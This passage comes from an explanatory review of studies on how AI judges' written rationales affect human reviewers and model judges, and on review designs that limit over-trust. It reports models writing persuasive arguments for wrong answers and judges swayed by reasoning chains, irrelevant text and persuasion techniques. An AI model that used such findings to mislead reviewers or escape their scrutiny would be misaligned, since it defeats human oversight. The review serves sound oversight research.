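The researchers also varied the wording, using words like "definitely" and "clear" in some versions and "might" and "perhaps" in others. People reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as confident wording making people less critical. However, these averages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since the error-reporting rate for the three flawed kinds alone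 averages about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. The effect was largest for missing steps, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

### Studies in which explanations helped or changed little

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit. Eighty science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. "Recovery" below means rejecting the model's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

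| What came with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Recovery from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanation accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, which persuasion alone can't explain. They were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. The other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The students who saw the explanation still over-trusted the model, leaving more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

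The study has few participants, but its main weakness is that the recovery figures come from only four wrong answers. They therefore depend heavily on whether those four explanations happened to contain faults that students could see. The paper also prints identical test statistics for recovery and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a mistake. The 24-point difference in final accuracy is still large enough to take seriously.

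The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people work out which shape completes a pattern. Five groups of 20 people solved ten puzzles each, and four of the groups had help from an AI system that was again right on six. The unaided group got 24.6% right and the aided groups got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the aided groups. People who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. That difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055 across the groups).

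In another puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer and rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

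The largest of the neutral results comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 320 people used a short table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three groups for each task also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and people learned after each decision whether they had been right.

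Accuracy didn't change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none, and seemed to follow them less often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often would normally make people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this didn't happen because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and people who saw explanations were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who saw only the prediction.

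### What the reader can check on the page

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld suggest why results are so mixed. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the reader verify the answer. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, since even a faithful explanation is little help if checking it takes too much effort. Faithfulness matters more to someone trying to learn, over many cases, what a system is good at.

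The table sets this idea against the experiments. The accuracy figures for the factual questions are averages of the two halves of the test.

| Task | What a reader could check on the page | System's accuracy | Final accuracy, answer alone and with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Little except internal contradictions | 50% | 44.5% and 47.7% |
| Engineering exam problems | The derivation, with enough training | 50% | 53.8% and 58.3% |
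| Law-school logic questions | Each step, against the passage | 60% | 48.5% and 72.5% |
| Visual puzzles | The shapes, after matching words to pictures | 60% | No significant change |
| Income and course results | The facts cited, but not the outcome | About 70% | No significant change |

The biggest gain came on the law-school questions, where the text contains everything that bears on the answer, so a reader can test each step of the explanation against the passage. In the income and course predictions, by contrast, a reader can confirm the facts in an explanation without learning whether the prediction is right. For example, knowing that a student studies five to ten hours a week and has missed only two classes doesn't establish whether he passed.

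The system's accuracy can't explain the pattern, although it affects how much over-trust costs. With separate increases in acceptance, Δr for right answers and Δw for wrong ones, the earlier formula for the change in accuracy on two-option questions becomes

qΔr − (1 − q)Δw

The increases of 11.0 and 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues measured produce a gain of 3.2 points for a system that is right half the time. If people reacted the same way to a system that is right 80% of the time, the gain would be 7.9 points, although they would still accept 82.8% of its wrong answers. But the logic questions and the visual puzzles both used a system that was right 60% of the time, and only the logic questions showed a benefit. The income and course predictions came from the most accurate system and showed no benefit.

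The visual puzzles don't fit easily with Fok and Weld's account, because all the evidence was on the page there too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers had to put effort into translating sentences about shapes back into pictures. But the two tasks also used different models to write the explanations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that effort.

Making reasoning easier to check may not help if the reasoning also gets longer. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had 80 people each check four of a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. One group read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other read the reasoning as separate steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result, and could click to see which earlier steps it relied on. This second group found the format more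 useful and easier to use, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for the first group, a difference that isn't significant. Only 13 of the 37 people in the second group caught at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 in the first, so there was no sign that the new format helped.

The structured solutions were about three times as long, and Schröppel thinks the length may have cancelled out the advantage. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also found long reasoning repetitive and hard to follow. They lost track when the model corrected itself, and checked individual steps against a web search or their own knowledge.

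Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The evidence has to be available, and checking the explanation against it has to be easy enough that people do it. The fault also has to be visible in the text, like a contradiction rather than an omission.

A judge's complaint about a broken word limit meets these conditions, but praise for an essay's "greater depth" doesn't. The innovation-screening experiment by Lane and colleagues is consistent with this distinction, since GPT-4's reasons swayed reviewers only on criteria they couldn't settle from the application. None of these studies varied whether the evidence was on the page while keeping the task the same, so checkability is the most plausible explanation of the differences but is unproven.

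### When the reader is another model

Language-model judges also read explanations, because the answers they review often include reasoning. In the bookshop case, GPT-4 found the right total on its own but accepted a wrong one after seeing it in an assistant's answer.

In an early test on both people and model evaluators, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) had models argue for the second-best answer to common-sense questions. GPT-4's arguments raised people's rating of how convincing the wrong answer was from 2.96 to 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the three model evaluators also found the wrong answers more convincing. The human ratings are better evidence, because the paper prints the same evaluator ratings for arguments by three different models, which looks like a copying error. The test was harsher than one with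 ordinary explanations, because the models were told to convince an audience.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used ordinary reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2% right. Judges then decided whether each answer was correct, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The first figure in each cell is for the answer alone. The last two columns convert the paper's shares of all answers into shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers.

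| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every wrong answer after reading the reasoning. The two judges that improved did so mainly by becoming stricter, which helps when more than three-quarters of the answers are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the right answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the reasoning lowered Claude's agreement with the truth from 84.6% to 78.4%. Good writing swayed even strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading the reasoning.

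When questions are easy, a judge's overall accuracy can hide how often it accepts wrong answers. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it accepted 99% of them. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues then inserted irrelevant but true statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, yet most judges accepted fewer of them. With four such statements at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. Placing the statements at the end had a much smaller effect. The smoothness of the text evidently influenced the verdicts, apart from its content about the question. None of the judges wrote out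 its own reasoning before deciding, so a judge that works through the problem first might be less affected.

An explanation can affect a reader in two ways, by making her more willing to accept answers in general or by making her better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured the two separately for 14 judges that check answers to questions about images. If a judge rejects a share C of wrong answers and a share I of right ones, then

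d′ = z(C) − z(I) and c = ½[z(C) + z(I)]

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the judge distinguishes right from wrong better, and a lower c means that it accepts more readily.

Without explanations, the judges rejected on average 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. With a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6%. Calculated from these averages, c fell from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ rose only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations made the judges more lenient but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this shift.

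Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense information, and on average these worked no better than a plain explanation. Generic text with no specific support for the answer didn't raise acceptance. Ordinary, relevant arguments for the answer swayed the judges, and good explanations look the same. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, though Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions.

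Models also share people's difficulty in noticing missing steps. When Park and colleagues gave six models the same flawed moral reasoning, the models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the possible kinds of error, and both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

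## Ways to keep the reasoning and limit over-trust

A developer can have the judge write its reasoning before the verdict but show the reviewer only the verdict. Reasoning can make the judge right more often, but reading it can make reviewers worse at catching the judge's remaining mistakes.

The invented example below ignores, for now, any right verdicts that reviewers wrongly overturn.

| Design | Judge's accuracy | Judge's errors that reviewers catch | Final decisions that are wrong |
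|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 80% | 40% | 20% × 0.60 = 12% |
| Rationale visible | 85% | 15% | 15% × 0.85 = 12.75% |
| Rationale written but hidden | 85% | 40% | 15% × 0.60 = 9% |

If the judge is right with probability a, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the share of wrong final decisions is

(1 − a)(1 − c)

where 1 − c is over-trust. With these numbers, a visible rationale beats no rationale only if reviewers still catch more than 20% of the errors. To beat a hidden rationale, it has to raise the catch rate above 40%, because the judge's accuracy is the same whether or not anyone reads its reasons.

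The 9% holds only if reviewers catch the same share of a better judge's errors, and they may catch a smaller share. Reasoning improves the final result only when it corrects errors that reviewers would have missed. Out of 100 verdicts, the judge without a rationale gets 20 wrong, and reviewers catch 8 of them. If reasoning corrects 5 of those 8, reviewers catch only 3 of the remaining 15, and 12 final decisions are still wrong.

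Reviewers also overturn some right verdicts. If w is the share that they overturn, the total becomes

(1 − a)(1 − c) + aw

With s for shown and h for hidden, showing the rationale pays when

a(w_h − w_s) > (1 − a)(c_h − c_s)

In the example, showing the rationale increases missed errors by 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 percentage points. To make up for this, it would have to lower the share of right verdicts that reviewers overturn by more than 4.4 points. That is quite possible, since explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points in the experiment with the fictional model Theta.

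### Two warnings that pull in opposite directions

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes ways that language-model judges can mislead people who evaluate search systems. In the "rubber-stamp effect", people who see a model's label before forming their own view tend to conform to it, even when it is demonstrably wrong, and they check less as they tire. In "black-box labeling", a complicated judgment is reduced to a single label, and nobody can tell what the label is based on. A reviewer may then accept the label because there is nothing specific to examine.

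Showing reviewers less of a judge's reasoning is the obvious way to discourage rubber-stamping, but it makes the judge's labels more of a black box. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's rationales may be flawed and that people therefore have to assess them critically, without rubber-stamping them too. For complex labels, they recommend splitting the task into small steps and having both models and people state their reasons at several stages.

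Rubber-stamping is also hard to recognise from agreement figures. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether a cited passage supported a sentence. They agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label without a rationale. The two conditions covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap. Another person reassessed from scratch 537 of the cases where the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed, and matched GPT-4o in about half of them and the original assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, so seeing GPT-4o's label could have corrected mistakes as well as caused them.

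Agreement among reviewers can be misleading. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a model's explanations while labelling data agreed more with the model's labels, and therefore with each other. A team that measures quality by reviewer agreement would count this as an improvement.

### Hiding the rationale or showing it on request

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a judge's output to show human raters. The judge, built at Google DeepMind, decided whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the judge was least confident, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences with different parts of this output or with no help.

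People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the judge was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when it was right but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm, which suggests that the reasons made it more persuasive. The same pattern appeared for subjective rejections in the MIT Solve experiment.

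Hiding the reasoning therefore lowered people's accuracy from 86% to 79.3% on the cases the judge got right. It was still worthwhile here because the judge was wrong on four cases in ten. In a later round, after practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult ones. Showing the full output with its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than giving them no help.

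A compromise is to show the rationale only when the reviewer asks for it. Many reviewers won't ask, just as most people in the Theta experiment never opened a source. A reviewer who does ask probably already has a doubt, and a persuasive rationale could resolve it correctly or lead her to drop a valid objection.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested a related design with 204 people. They turned a model's rationale into a map of short statements for and against the answer, which readers could expand for detail. Compared with ordinary text, the map improved trust calibration (how well people's trust matched the model's correctness) on verbal reasoning but worsened it on visual reasoning. People preferred the text for verbal reasoning and the map for visual reasoning, which was the format with worse calibration in each case. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a poor basis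 for choosing a display. The map changed both the layout and the amount of text shown, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of letting readers expand the statements.

### Having the person decide first

A judge's verdict and rationale can't influence a decision that a reviewer commits to before seeing them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness testimonies in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own rating before seeing the system's, and the other group gave theirs afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the system's rating while it was on the screen.

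| Accuracy in the case where the AI was wrong | Person first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision with the AI's rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who decided first made much better initial judgments, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the wrong rating. The difference in the bottom row is not significant. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with a wrong AI rating. With the rating on the screen, 31.3% of the person-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group judged all three of those cases correctly.

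*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an article on Dietz's approach to judging, cites this study as evidence that showing the AI's assessment first "usually leads to blind agreement". The figures don't support that. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating, while 58 gave the right one and the other 67 must have chosen "medium". The system mostly made people unsure of a conclusion that the testimonies supported. A wrong verdict from a judge might similarly lead a reviewer to call a tie between two outputs when one is clearly better.

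The fictitious system never gave reasons, so these experiments can't show whether a rationale would have swayed people more. They suggest that a team should keep the reviewer's first decision instead of letting her quietly revise it. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement.

That procedure takes a lot of work. Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time and a judge 85%, on two-option cases, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32.5% of cases, all of which the third party has to examine. In another 3.75%, both will choose the wrong option, so the error will go unnoticed. The share of these unnoticed errors would be higher if, as is likely, people and models find some of the same cases difficult.

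Deciding first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", devices that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that these functions reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of psychiatric violence and three forcing functions failed. Earlier research described in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that the most effective functions were often those that people considered frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer with hundreds of verdicts to check may start entering careless first decisions just to reach the next screen.

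### Tying each claim to a quoted passage

Another design, suggested by the quotations in the Google DeepMind study, is to require the judge to support each claim in its rationale with a passage from the output or source. A judge that must choose its evidence before scoring, and cannot change it afterward, already collects these passages. A program can then check that each quotation is exact, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it supports the claim.

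Reviewers are more likely to look at evidence that is close at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to use or reject a model's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents with a click on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim.

But people who saw an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. People used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. The differences in how often people used wrong verdicts are not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations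 caused over-trust when the evidence was easy to reach. A team that wants reviewers to read the evidence could show the quotations first and the judge's interpretation afterwards.

A judge can quote accurately but selectively, such as by quoting an elegant sentence from the output it prefers and leaving out a factual error two lines later. Omissions are also awkward to show with quotations. If a summary omits a recall date, the judge has to quote the article's sentence about the date, and the reviewer has to search the whole summary to confirm that the date isn't there.

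### Breaking the verdict into small facts

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) goes further and has people, rather than the judge, decide what matters. They list the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer to a particular question should contain, and the judge only checks whether each answer contains them.

In her example, an expert reads anonymised answers about the avocado trade, highlights a statement that the industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups, and adds a note that crime is rising because of the fruit's popularity. A language model turns the highlight and note into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime in Mexico, which the expert can edit. The tool then shows which answers would match this question, or nugget, and gives a grade and a supporting quotation for each, so the expert can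 check whether the wording is too narrow or too broad before saving it.

The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. These categories determine which facts count for more, a choice the judge in the earlier rubric test often left unexplained. Suppose answer A contains both of the "must have" facts and one of three "should have" facts, while answer B contains one "must have" fact and all three "should have" facts. B contains more facts, but it lacks a critical one, which makes it unacceptable under a rule a person set before the judge saw either answer.

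This design addresses both warnings about human review. The expert forms a view before seeing any suggestion from the model, so there is no verdict to approve uncritically. The final score also breaks down into separate matches, and a reviewer who disputes it can look up the quotation behind each one. The judge can still match wrongly, but a reviewer can check whether an answer mentions the criminal groups much faster than whether it deserves an 8.

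The main drawback is the expert time required. Each question needs its own nuggets, so they suit a fixed set of test questions better than a stream of new ones. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no experiment with users, so nobody has shown that it reduces over-trust. Experts who take their nuggets from existing answers may also overlook facts that none of those answers include.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, provide some evidence on splitting a judgment into parts when the model, rather than a developer, chooses the parts. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 points for factual search questions and 25 points for questions about long texts. It did not improve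 deception detection. The researchers suggest that the subtasks covered the topic of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Qualities like tone or originality may be lost in the same way when a developer reduces them to a list of facts. The gains also come from small samples, since there were only 191 questions across all the subjects.

### The case against hiding reasons

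Some people need rationales even if reviewers decide better without them. A student whose essay failed can't appeal effectively if she knows only the score, and an auditor who sees only scores can't find out whether a judge has been applying the wrong criterion. Developers also need rationales to help them find faults in their criteria.

Reviewers also sometimes find the judge's mistakes by reading its reasons. One participant in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." On the law-school questions discussed earlier, students corrected more of the model's wrong answers when they saw its explanation. If the rationale were hidden on a task like that, reviewers would catch fewer mistakes and make more wrong decisions.

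The law may also require human review. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, note that the European Union's AI Act mandates human supervision of AI in high-impact areas. A supervisor who can't see the system's reasons can redo a decision but can't examine how the system reached it. Vicente and Matute also found that a warning about AI error reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system, so a team that shows rationales can at least add such a warning.

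Much of this conflict disappears if different people see the rationale at different times. The system can store every rationale, withhold it from the reviewer until she has recorded her decision, and release it to auditors and anyone who appeals. An auditor would still need cue tests to learn what caused a verdict. A person who appeals should also get the reviewer's own reasons, since the reviewer made the final decision.

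### Measuring the effect with planted errors

No published figure can tell a team how its own reviewers will react to its own judge. Dietz and colleagues suggest checking whether people are paying attention by inserting randomly flipped or misleading labels into their work and rewarding those who catch them. With random assignment, the same idea can measure what the rationale does:

1. Collect cases with verdicts that careful experts, who haven't seen the judge's output, have confirmed as right or wrong.
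2. Randomly assign each reviewer to see either the verdicts alone or the verdicts with their rationales.
3. Count how many wrong verdicts each group catches and how many right verdicts it overturns.
4. Put both rates into the formula above, together with the judge's accuracy in normal use.

The wrong verdicts planted to test reviewers should preferably be the judge's own mistakes. If the team flips a right verdict and asks the judge to defend the new one, the rationale may be weaker than one that accompanies a real error, and reviewers will catch the error too easily. Flipping the verdict but keeping the old rationale is worse, because the two contradict each other. The team also has to remove the planted errors before it uses any of the decisions.

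The last step matters because a test normally contains far more errors than everyday work. Suppose reviewers who see rationales catch 15% of wrong verdicts and overturn 1% of right ones, while reviewers who see only verdicts catch 40% and overturn 5%.

| Judge's accuracy | Wrong final decisions, rationale shown | Wrong final decisions, rationale hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 43.0% | 32.5% |
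| 85% | 13.6% | 13.25% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 10.5% |

Hiding the rationale looks far better in the test, but it makes almost no difference when the judge is right 85% of the time and does harm when the judge is right 90% of the time. At 90%, reviewers without rationales also do worse than if they accepted every verdict, which would leave 10% wrong.

A team needs more cases to detect a smaller effect. It needs about 50 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 40% to 30%, it needs about 360 in each group. Both figures assume independent decisions, so a team with only a few reviewers needs more decisions.

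Reviewers who see errors in half of their cases may also become more suspicious than usual. A lower error rate makes the test more realistic but requires more cases. At a 15% error rate, each group needs 2,400 cases to include 360 wrong verdicts. The team should repeat the test once its reviewers have more experience, because practice changed the effect of every kind of help that Jain and colleagues retested.
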